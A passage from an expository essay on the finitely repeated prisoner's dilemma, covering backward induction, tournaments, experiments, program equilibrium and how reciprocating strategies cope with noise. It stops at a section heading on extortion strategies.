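The simplest of these mean strategies is tat for tit. It defects until its opponent defects, then cooperates until its opponent defects again, and so on. Two tat-for-tit players both defect in the first round and cooperate ever after. At δ = 0.9 they earn 28 points each, only 2 fewer than two nice players would. They lose those 2 points by testing each other with a defection, but the same test gains 20 points against someone who always cooperates, because tat for tit then defects in every round and earns 50 points instead of 30. So a small, steady supply of unconditional cooperators, which mutation can provide, is enough to keep defecting first advantageous.

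Tat for tit and tit for tat do badly against each other, falling into a three-round cycle that gives tat for tit 21.8 points and tit for tat 18.3. A rare newcomer using either strategy therefore scores less than the established players of the other strategy score among themselves. When only these two strategies are present, the outcome depends on their starting shares. With these payoffs, tit for tat takes over if it starts with more than about 54 percent of the population, and below that share, tat for tit does.

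## A hundred rounds with a known end

Both nice and mean strategies depend on a later round in which the other player can respond. If both players know which round is the last, neither can respond to a defection in that round, and by a standard argument in game theory, they then have no reason to cooperate in any earlier round either. The same problem arises in any interaction with an announced end, including the ten-round games that researchers give language models and a race whose winner ends the game.

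### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose a match lasts exactly three rounds and both players know it. In round 3 no move can affect later play, so the players face the single-round game and both defect, whatever happened before. In round 2 each player can therefore count on 1 point from round 3, whichever move it makes now. Adding that point to every outcome doesn't change which move scores higher, so both defect in round 2. By the same reasoning, both defect in round 1.

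| Points a player earns from this round to the end | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Round 2, counting 1 point still to come | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Round 1, counting 2 points still to come | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Each player ends up with 3 points, when constant cooperation would have given each 9. This reasoning, called backward induction, works for a match of any known length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes constant defection the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Other Nash equilibria exist, but they differ only in what the strategies would do after sequences of moves that never occur. If either player ever cooperated, the last one to do so could have defected in that round instead and lost nothing later, because both players defect in all the remaining rounds anyway.

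The argument needs stronger assumptions about the players' knowledge the further back it goes. In round 3, a player only has to know its own payoffs and that the match is ending. In round 2, it must also know that its opponent is rational and will defect in round 3 regardless. In round 1, it must also know that the opponent knows the same about it. Otherwise the opponent might cooperate in round 2 in the hope of a reward. Each extra round adds a layer of knowledge, so a 100-round match needs 99 layers. Theorists usually assume all the layers at once by giving the players common knowledge of the payoffs, the length and each other's rationality. This means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

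The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and others have objected to a further assumption, that players keep expecting rational play from an opponent who has so far played irrationally. Under this assumption, each player still expects a defection in round 51 after 50 rounds of mutual cooperation. Some philosophers conclude that the argument undermines itself. If cooperating makes the opponent doubt a player's rationality, and that doubt leads the opponent to cooperate too, then a rational player has a reason to cooperate.

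Gregory Kavka pointed out in 1983 that the players don't seem to need to know the exact length of the match, only an upper limit that both know. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second, and who will live less than a thousand years, cannot deal with the same customer more than a trillion times. Backward induction from the trillionth sale then implies that the two should cheat each other at the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the usual assumptions also require both of them to know the chance of another sale at every stage, and so to know exactly which sale is the last possible one, which no real shopkeeper or customer knows.

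### A contest to defect one round earlier

Players who know the length of the game have to decide when to defect first. Suppose two players would otherwise play tit for tat for 100 rounds and earn 300 points each. If only one of them defects in round 100, that player earns 302 and the other earns 297. If both do, each earns 298. Against an opponent who will defect only in round 100, it is better to defect from round 99 onwards, which earns 300 points to the opponent's 295.

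Whatever round the opponent has chosen, a player does best by starting to defect exactly one round earlier, which earns 2 points more than starting in the same round. Starting two rounds earlier earns no more than starting in the same round, because the extra round of mutual defection cancels that gain. Each time the opponent catches up, both players earn 2 points less than when they last started together, and after a hundred such steps they defect throughout and earn 100 points each.

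In 2011, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, entered strategies in a tournament of 100-round matches whose length everyone knew. The payoffs were 7 points for defecting against a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The 25 entries contained 21 distinct strategies (four people submitted "always defect"), and the organizer added a random player. More than half of the strategies were designed to defect at the end.

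| Plan for the end of the match | Number of strategies |
|---|---|
| Never defect first | 6 |
| Defect in round 100 | 7 |
| Defect in rounds 99 and 100 | 3 |
| Defect in rounds 98, 99 and 100 | 1 |
| No special plan, but not nice | 4 |

The winner of the round robin, entered under the name malthrin, played tit for tat, switched to permanent defection against hostile opponents, and always defected in rounds 99 and 100. Second place went to a similar strategy by Eugine_Nier that waited until round 100 to defect unconditionally, and third to benelliott's Second Chance, which began defecting in round 98. None of the six nice strategies reached the top five. But the bottom two strategies were always defect and one that opened with five defections, although neither lost a match.

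The best round to start defecting depended on the other strategies in the field. Against a nice strategy that retaliated at once, defecting only in round 100 earned 403 points, and defecting from round 99 earned 400. Against a strategy that itself defected in round 100, waiting until round 100 earned 397 points, and defecting from round 99 again earned 400. In a field of six nice strategies and seven last-round defectors, the two plans scored almost the same.

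The organizer also ran an evolutionary contest, in which each strategy started with 90 copies and gained or lost copies according to its score. The strategy that always defected was extinct by the sixth generation. After 100 generations, malthrin's strategy was first again and Eugine_Nier's was second. Caerbannog's version of tit for tat, which forgave one defection in five and defected in the last round, was third.

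A longer run of 1,000 generations, with eleven extra strategies from readers of the organizer's blog, ended differently. By generation 600, only three strategies were left. Malthrin's strategy and one of the new strategies began defecting in round 99, and the third, Second Chance, began in round 98. The table shows what a strategy earned in each pairing.

| | Opponent defects from round 99 | Opponent defects from round 98 |
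|---|---|---|
| Defects from round 99 | 394 | 390 |
| Defects from round 98 | 397 | 391 |

These totals also form a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting from round 98 earns more against either opponent, but when both strategies do it, each earns 391 points instead of 394. Second Chance finished with 1,374 copies, and the other two had 625 between them. A strategy that defected from round 97 would have overtaken Second Chance in the same way, but nobody had entered one, and the simulation created no new strategies.

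The process can take a long time even when earlier defectors are available. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations playing matches of fixed length. Defectors always exploited and eliminated cooperation in the end, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

### The first hundred rounds

The first people known to have played the game didn't come close to defecting in every round. In January 1950, Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play it 100 times at RAND. The two could communicate only through their moves. The payoffs, in cents, were better for Williams than for Alchian.

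| Alchian's payoff, Williams's payoff | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents if both had always defected, or 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, according to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Together, these figures imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, while Alchian alone defected in 18 and Williams alone in 8.

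Both men wrote comments as they played. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect, while Williams soon saw the value of cooperating. Healy describes a recurring cycle in *Incentivized Experiments*. The two would be stuck in mutual defection until Williams cooperated. Alchian would follow, cooperate for a while and then defect again, and Williams would punish him. Williams wrote that he was trying "to coax Alchian into mutually profitable actions", and the spells of cooperation grew longer. In other comments he called Alchian "the stinker" and "a shady character".

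Alchian's defections seem to have had more to do with the unequal payoffs than with the end of the match, since he resented earning less than Williams. In *Cooperation and fairness*, De Herdt (2003) re-examines the players' comments and argues that their concern with fairness was much more than an excuse to free ride.

Both players worried in their notes about the approaching end, but they cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. The contest to defect first covered only the last two rounds. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

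Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people don't play Nash equilibria and tend instead to split the difference. John Nash disagreed in a letter, which they printed with their report and Roth reproduces. He argued that the players were in one long game, not a hundred separate ones. He granted that constant defection was the only exact equilibrium, but pointed out that two players using what is now called grim trigger would be "very nearly at equilibrium". In a match worth 300 points to each, either player could gain at most 2 points by switching strategies, less than 1 percent.

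Nash also thought that 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason back through, so he expected people to play roughly as they would in a match with no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". That describes rounds 99 and 100 well. The 40 rounds without mutual cooperation surprised him more, and he said he would have thought the players more rational.

Theorists later made both of Nash's suggestions precise. If players don't mind missing a small enough gain, cooperating in all but the last few rounds can be an approximate equilibrium. The same is true if the players are simple machines with too few internal states to count to the final rounds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that both approaches also allow equilibria with very little cooperation.

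### A small chance of facing tit for tat

A third explanation keeps the players fully rational and drops only the assumption that each is certain the other is too. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that cooperation can be rational for most of a long match if a player thinks there is even a small chance that the opponent simply plays tit for tat.

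At δ = 0.9, a player facing a stranger who either plays tit for tat or always defects does better with tit for tat if the chance that the stranger reciprocates exceeds 1 in 17. Over 100 rounds, that threshold falls to 1 in 197, or about half a percent, because tit for tat scores just 1 point less than always defecting against a defector but 196 more against a tit-for-tat player (300 instead of 104).

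This calculation is too pessimistic, because a rational opponent would not always defect. If it defects in round 1, it reveals that it isn't a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies to the remaining rounds, and it earns 5 + 99 = 104 points. If it imitates tit for tat and the first player cooperates, it can earn 3 points a round for 98 rounds and then defect in the last two, for a total of 300. A rational opponent therefore has a strong reason to act like a tit-for-tat player for most of the match, which gives the first player a strong reason to cooperate.

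The imitation has to break down near the end. If a player in round 99 will defect in round 100 whatever happens, cooperating now earns 8 points over the two rounds against a real tit-for-tat player (3 and then 5), but only 1 against an imitator who has started to defect. Defecting now earns 6 against a tit-for-tat player and 2 against an imitator. Cooperating in round 99 therefore makes sense only if the chance that the opponent really plays tit for tat is above 1/3.

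If only one opponent in a hundred was a tit-for-tat player at the start, the chance of facing one can reach 1/3 only after nearly all the imitators have revealed themselves by defecting. In the equilibria that Kreps and colleagues describe, rational players therefore cooperate early and start defecting close to the final round.

Even a player who is certain that the opponent is rational may cooperate if it believes that the opponent suspects it of doubting this. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation also becomes possible in equilibrium after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

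These results explain cooperation a little too easily, because the same approach can support any level of cooperation, as Fudenberg and Maskin showed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Suspecting that an opponent plays tit for tat leads to cooperation, but other suspicions lead to other outcomes. The theory therefore supports early niceness only among players who find reciprocators more plausible than other irrational opponents. That may be a fair assumption about people after decades of advice to play tit for tat.

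### People in finite games

Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation theory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted people's play well. But reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because a sizeable share of people cooperate even in a single round with a stranger, where they have no reputation to build. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared single-round and repeated games in *Cooperation without Reputation* to separate reputation from altruism.

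Experiments had long given conflicting results on whether people learn to defect earlier when they play many finite matches. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pooled the earlier data and ran a new experiment with matches of four and eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. They found two patterns that had obscured each other.

The length of the match and the payoffs had a large effect on how often people cooperated at the start, although backward induction predicts no effect. Much of this effect depended on a threshold, the lowest probability of meeting a reciprocator at which cooperation was worth trying. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 1/197 for 100 rounds, 1/13 for eight and 1/5 for four. People cooperated more at first when the threshold was low.

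With experience, however, play moved toward what backward induction predicts in every version of the game. People settled on strategies that cooperate with a cooperator until a chosen round and then defect. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as people gained experience, so the contest to defect one round earlier played out gradually over many matches. Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each person's choices, used it to simulate much longer experience, and found that cooperation can take a long time to unravel.

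Cooperation also depends on how quickly players can retaliate. In the experiments of *A Continuous Dilemma*, people played for 60 seconds and could change their move at any moment, while payoffs accumulated continuously. Typically, both players cooperated about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers divided play into eight periods, cooperation fell to less than half that rate, and in single-round games it was close to zero. With one-second periods, it was nearly as high as in continuous play.

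All the repeated versions had a definite end, so backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of them. But a player who defects first gains only until the opponent reacts. When periods are short, that gain is a small part of the total payoff, so there is little reason to defect one step before the opponent.

### Humanity against a paperclip maximizer

Most of these explanations assume that the players can't reason far enough, don't care about 2 points in 300, or suspect each other of being irrational. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what two players without such limitations should do. In *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008), humanity plays exactly 100 rounds against a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips exist. A companion post, *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, specifies that this machine feels neither pleasure nor pain and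 would not feel betrayed, so that readers have no reason to care about its payoff for the machine's sake.

In each round, mutual cooperation saves 2 million human lives and produces 2 paperclips. Mutual defection saves 1 million lives and produces 1 paperclip. If only one side defects, it gets 3 million lives or 3 paperclips, and the other side gets nothing. Under standard theory, both sides defect in all hundred rounds, which saves 100 million people instead of the 200 million that cooperation would have saved. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone really believes this is the rational outcome.

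Yudkowsky mainly criticizes the view that rational players must defect in a single round but would cooperate over a hundred. Backward induction applies the single-round argument to each round in turn, starting with the last, so anyone who accepts that argument but still expects cooperation has to explain which step fails.

Many readers answered, in effect, with the argument of Kreps and colleagues: humanity can't be sure that the maximizer will always defect, and trying cooperation risks little. With these payoffs, opening with tit for tat saves more lives than always defecting if the chance that the maximizer reciprocates is above 1/99. This is a good answer for humanity, which would know very little about such a machine. Yudkowsky replied by supposing that both players are superintelligences and that neither sees a realistic chance that the other is stupid, in which case the readers' argument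 no longer applies.

Yudkowsky also objected to calling a player irrational if it does better than the rational ones, since rational players would then wish they were stupider. One commenter answered that the harm in such cases comes from other players knowing you are rational, not from rationality itself. This reply is correct as a defence of the standard theory, but it also suggests that a player would have good reason to change itself if it could prove the change to others.

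Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that his condition for cooperating with the maximizer was that it would "one-box on Newcomb's Problem" with him as the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the chooser to take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. A one-boxer takes only the closed box because it treats its choice as linked to the prediction, so the maximizer would have to treat its move as linked to Yudkowsky's prediction of it. If the link holds in both directions, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both sides prefer mutual cooperation.

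If the condition holds, however, the number of rounds doesn't matter, because the same reasoning supports cooperating in a single round. Yudkowsky accepts this and says the policy applies equally to every round. It is harder to find out whether the condition holds. As one commenter objected, humanity cannot assume that the maximizer reasons as humans do without having seen its code. Playing the game wouldn't settle this either, since a plan to defect in round 100 would stay hidden until then. If the maximizer didn't behave as expected, Yudkowsky would consider switching to tit for tat, which brings back the ordinary problem of the last round.

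### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can, in principle, have the knowledge that humanity lacks in Yudkowsky's example. If each program can read the other's code before it moves, its choice can depend on what the other will do. A program can then retaliate without needing a later round, and backward induction fails at its first step, because a program may no longer gain by defecting in the last round.

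The simplest such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that each program has access to the other's code and neither player gains by submitting a different program. With this version, an extra space in one player's code is enough to make both programs defect.

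A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes programs built by the philosopher Peter Danielson that avoided this problem with some opponents, including their own copies, but not with all.

In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) replaced simulation with proof. Their basic program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one. Suppose two people write FairBots, A and B, differently enough that neither program recognizes the other as a copy. A cooperates only if it can prove that B will, and B only if it can prove that A will. They can still cooperate because of a theorem that the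 logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

1. Let S be the statement that A and B cooperate with each other.
2. If S has a proof, then A can find a proof that B cooperates, so A cooperates. In the same way, B can find a proof that A cooperates, so B cooperates. S is therefore true.
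3. Step 2 uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can itself prove that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

FairBot cannot be exploited. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, it cannot prove that a defector will cooperate, so FairBot defects against always defect and gets 1 point. No opponent can get 5 points from FairBot, which makes a pair of FairBots a program equilibrium. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 3 points, as a nice strategy would. LaVictoire and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and its own copies but defects against unconditional cooperators, because it also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against always defect.

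For this kind of cooperation, each program must see the code that will actually run, since a player who could show one program and run another would defect. The proof searches also need a limit, or FairBot would search forever for a proof that an always-defect program will cooperate. Löb's original theorem doesn't cover limited searches, but Andrew Critch later proved a version that does, provided the limits are high enough.

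The code must also be simple enough to prove things about. FairBot's rule takes a few lines, while the behaviour of a large neural network depends on billions of numbers. Being able to read the code also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and FairBot fails to cooperate with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because FairBot can prove that this program will defect.

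## One mistake between two reciprocating players

In nearly every defection discussed so far, one player meant to defect and the other saw the move correctly. But people also press the wrong button or misread messages, and game theorists call such errors noise. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) defines the noise level as the probability that a player makes the opposite of the move it intended. A player can also misread the other's move, which causes different problems. Tit for tat performs poorly under both kinds of error.

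### How one error spreads

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by accident in round 5. B retaliates in round 6, A retaliates in round 7, and so on. Each player then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Joss's program fell into the same alternation with tit for tat.

Only another error can end the alternation. In each round one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate from then on. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until one of them cooperates by mistake, which restarts the alternation.

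If errors are rare and equally likely on every move, each of these phases lasts equally long on average. Every second phase is an alternation, and the others are split evenly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each player therefore averages 2.5 points in half of the rounds, 3 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, for an overall average of 2.25. All four outcomes are equally common in the long run, so two players who tossed coins to choose their moves would do just as well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

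The long-run average doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. Let p be the probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated, and q the probability of cooperating after a defection. When both players use the same strategy, the formula in *Direct Reciprocity* for how often each cooperates simplifies to q/(1−p+q). If tit for tat makes errors at a rate ε, then p is 1−ε and q is ε, so the result is always 1/2. Rarer errors only delay the decline. At a rate of 1 percent, the first error comes after about 50 rounds, and a match of 151 rounds, the average length in Axelrod's second tournament, has about three errors.

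When Knight and colleagues reran that tournament with 1 percent noise, the overall cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent. Tit for tat lost first place and finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The comparison is a little unfair, as Knight and colleagues say, because many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had included them. In another tournament, with 10 percent noise, tit for tat came sixth of 21 strategies. One of those above it was the more tolerant tit for two tats. (Grim trigger is more fragile still, because a single error ends cooperation for good.)

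### Who defected first?

A's accidental defection in round 5 was the first of the match, but A's strategy is still nice because niceness depends on the rule a player is trying to follow. B cannot see that rule, only the move. With enough noise, very little can be inferred about either player from the first defection. If each move has a 1/8 chance of being reversed, two players who always intend to cooperate will produce at least one defection in 88 percent of eight-round matches.

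Misreading a move is worse, because the players no longer agree on what happened. Suppose A mistakes B's cooperation in round 5 for a defection and defects in round 6. Each player then believes that the other defected first and that its own play follows the rule. This can happen wherever players have to infer each other's moves, as some trained agents do and as AI companies would if they couldn't verify that a competitor had paused.

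In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed judging defections by whether they were justified. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund set out the rules in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997). Each player is in good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. A player in good standing who defects against a player in bad standing keeps its good standing. Any other defection is unjustified and leaves the player in bad standing.

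Under these rules, A is to blame for the whole series of defections between the two tit-for-tat players. A's accidental defection in round 5 was unjustified, so B's retaliation in round 6 was justified. But A cooperated in round 6, which left both players in good standing, so A's defection in round 7 was a new offence. The same is true of all A's later defections, although A is only copying B.

Standing turns "never defect first" into "never defect without provocation", where justified punishment doesn't count as provocation. Both rules forbid an unprovoked opening defection, but the second also forbids retaliating against retaliation, which is how tit for tat turns one accident into a feud. Boerlijst and colleagues note that no fixed number of recent moves is enough to work out who is in bad standing, since a long alternation of defections looks the same whoever started it. Players following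 the second rule therefore have to keep track of standing as they go.

### Generosity

The simplest fix is to leave some defections unpunished. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates after a defection with probability g, which should be 1/3 at these payoffs. After A's accident in round 5, B has a one-in-three chance of forgiving it in round 6, which restores cooperation at once. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of forgiving in round 7, and so on. On average, the players retaliate twice before cooperation resumes. The pair earns 5 points instead of 6 in each round when only one player defects, so they lose about 3 points in total from the accident and the retaliations. With 1 percent noise, each player averages about 2.97 points a round.

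The figure of 1/3 comes from Per Molander's formula for the most generosity a player can show without inviting exploitation. The formula takes the smaller of two limits.

1. Defecting once still gains 2 points, but the loss of 3 points in the next round now comes only with probability 1−g. Defecting once doesn't pay as long as 3(1−g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3.
2. A player who always defects earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1+4g. This is no more than the 3 points for cooperating as long as g is at most 1/2.

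(The Stanford Encyclopedia says 25 percent for these payoffs, but the formula it prints gives 1/3, which is also the figure that Boerlijst and colleagues use.)

Both limits assume that another round is practically certain. At δ = 0.9, the first limit falls to about 26 percent because the match may end before a defection is punished. At δ = 2/3, ordinary tit for tat only just deters a first defection, so any generosity would remove the deterrent.

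### Contrition

Sugden's own repair was contrite tit for tat, which cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is not. After the accident in round 5, A is in bad standing, so in round 6 A cooperates and B defects. A's cooperation restores its good standing, B keeps its own because its defection was justified, and both cooperate from round 7. Over rounds 5 and 6, A scores 5 and then 0, and B scores 0 and then 5. Each total is 1 point less than from two rounds of mutual cooperation.

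Contrition also solves a problem with ordinary tit for tat, whose players would do better not to carry out their punishments. With contrition, neither player has a reason to depart from the rule. At δ = 0.9, B expects 32 points from round 6 onwards by punishing a contrite player, and 30 by ignoring the defection. A expects 27 by accepting the punishment, and 25.3 by defecting once more and accepting it a round later.

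Sugden showed that contrite tit for tat is evolutionarily stable if players occasionally make the wrong move. Robert Boyd reached a similar result in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) for a modified tit for tat and for always defect. Boyd's earlier result with Lorberbaum is compatible with this because it assumed that nobody makes mistakes. When players do make mistakes, every sequence of moves sometimes occurs, so strategies that differ only in how they would respond to a defection earn different scores. Newcomers can then no longer spread by matching the established strategy's score.

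Contrition fails when a player misreads a move. If A mistakes B's cooperation in round 5 for a defection, A defects in round 6 and considers this justified. B, having cooperated, considers A's defection unjustified and punishes it in round 7. A expected cooperation by then, so A treats B's punishment as a new offence and punishes it in round 8. The players continue to alternate defections, as they would with ordinary tit for tat, and each considers its own defections justified.

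### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After the accident, A has earned 5 points and defects again in round 6, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 point and switch, so cooperation resumes in round 7. The strategy also works after a misreading, because the players don't need to agree about who was to blame.

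However, win-stay, lose-shift doesn't deter deliberate defection at these payoffs. A player who always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as cooperation earns. Since the 5 comes first, defecting earns more whenever δ is below 1. Win-stay, lose-shift is nice in a match without errors, but if it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points and therefore keeps defecting.

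Boerlijst and colleagues describe a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. Players lose more points after each accident, but they gain nothing by defecting deliberately when δ is above about 0.62. The table shows A's move and then B's for each round, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategy of both players | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Points the pair loses | Recovers from a misreading |
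|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 1 a round until the next error | No |
| Generous tit for tat | D, C | Varies | Varies | Varies | 3 on average | Yes |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | 2 | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 5 | Yes |
| Prudent Pavlov | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | 9 | Yes |

The best repair also depends on the opponents. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat was even better against players who had.

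Against always defect, both ordinary and contrite tit for tat average 1 point a round, generous tit for tat 2/3 of a point, and win-stay, lose-shift half a point. Generous strategies therefore have trouble becoming established among defectors. In simulations by Nowak and Sigmund that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, most populations of strategies that responded only to the other player's last move ended in constant defection. When the starting mix included something very close to tit for tat, it displaced the defectors, and generous tit for tat then replaced it. In later simulations, strategies could also respond to their own last move. Of these runs, 90% ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90% of those.

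When Boerlijst and colleagues let strategies take account of standing, contrite strategies did best. They ran 100 simulations at each of two temptation payoffs, 5.5 and 3.5, all starting from always defect. Contrite tit for tat or a similar strategy took over in 79 runs at the higher payoff and 71 at the lower. But these simulations included only errors of execution, which contrition can repair.

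### What people do

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how people deal with noise by having 384 people play repeated games at Harvard. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average. In most sessions the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's.

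Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. With a benefit of 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. With larger benefits, they cooperated in 49 to 61 percent. With a benefit of 8, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and with no errors. The table covers the last four matches of each session, when players had some experience.

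| Error rate | Cooperated, all rounds | Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call the behaviour in the third column leniency and that in the fourth forgiveness. Tit for tat is forgiving but not lenient. People were much more lenient when errors were possible, and many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Their leniency was probably more strategic than kind, since people who gave away more money in a later task were no more lenient.

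Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were somewhat less lenient and forgiving at the higher error rate. In theory, though, tolerance should not keep rising with noise. As the error rate approaches 1/2, players can learn almost nothing about each other's intentions from their moves and can no longer use moves to reward or punish, so the best reply is always to defect.

Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated what share of people used each of 20 strategies. With the largest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, 7 percent played tit for tat, 20 percent played tit for two tats, and 37 percent used other strategies that waited for two or three bad rounds in a row. Another 23 percent played always defect. Nobody seems to have used win-stay, lose-shift, although it would have been an equilibrium.

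The next table shows each strategy's expected points per match with an error rate of 1/8, given how the other people in those sessions played.

| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 21.0 |
| Grim trigger | 3.0 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Tit for tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 29.0 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 29.7 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 | 6.3 | 25.4 |
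| Defect first, then tit for two tats | 1.9 | 9.1 | 29.7 |

With a benefit of 3, always defect earned the most. At every larger benefit, the best strategy that people used was a lenient one. Always defect did very badly at the largest benefit, but people who never tried cooperating had little chance to find this out. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

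The last row of the table does not fit well with the advice never to defect first. With benefits of 5 and 8, the most profitable strategy would have been to defect in the first round and then play tit for two tats. Nobody did this, and it would have earned less than 1 percent more than the best cooperative strategy. With a benefit of 4, the best cooperative strategy earned about 5 percent less than one that opened with a defection. So many people let a first defection pass that defecting first carried very little penalty.

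### Passing off a defection as an error

Some people in the experiment said they tried to exploit this leniency by cooperating first to make a good impression and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the computer. Few seem to have kept this up. At most an estimated 2 percent of players cooperated once and then defected for the rest of the match.

In a short match, a partner can hardly detect an occasional deliberate defection. With an error rate of 1/8, a player who always intends to cooperate defects once in eight rounds on average, and a player who also intends one defection averages 1.75. About 26 percent of players who always intend to cooperate defect at least twice by accident, so it would be unfair to treat two defections as proof of bad faith. Over 80 rounds at the same rates, the averages would be 10 and 17.5, which are much easier to tell apart.

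How much a deliberate defector can gain depends on how the other player's strategy forgives. Tit for two tats never retaliates against an isolated defection. With the usual payoffs and no noise, a player who alternates between defection and cooperation against it earns 5 points, then 3, for an average of 4 per round, while tit for two tats averages 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues found that alternating also exploited tit for two tats in every version of their noisy game.

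Against generous tit for tat with g at 1/3, the same player earns 5 points for the defection and an average of 1 in the next round. The total of 6 is the same as two rounds of mutual cooperation would earn. If g were 1/2, the total would be 6.5, and regular defection would earn more than cooperation.

A player using contrite tit for tat doesn't have to judge whether a defection was deliberate. An opponent who defects without justification and then accepts the punishment earns 5 points over two rounds instead of 6 either way, so pretending it was an accident gains nothing, as long as both players saw the moves correctly.

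## Extortion strategies against players who never defect first

The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that a player can defect regularly without disguising its defections as errors, never earn less than its opponent, and still make cooperating in every round the opponent's best response. They called such strategies extortionate.

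As *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out, game theorists already knew from the folk theorem that most equilibria of the repeated game give one player more than the other. They were surprised to learn that one player can impose this inequality alone, using a fixed rule based only on the previous round.

### Four probabilities that tie two scores together

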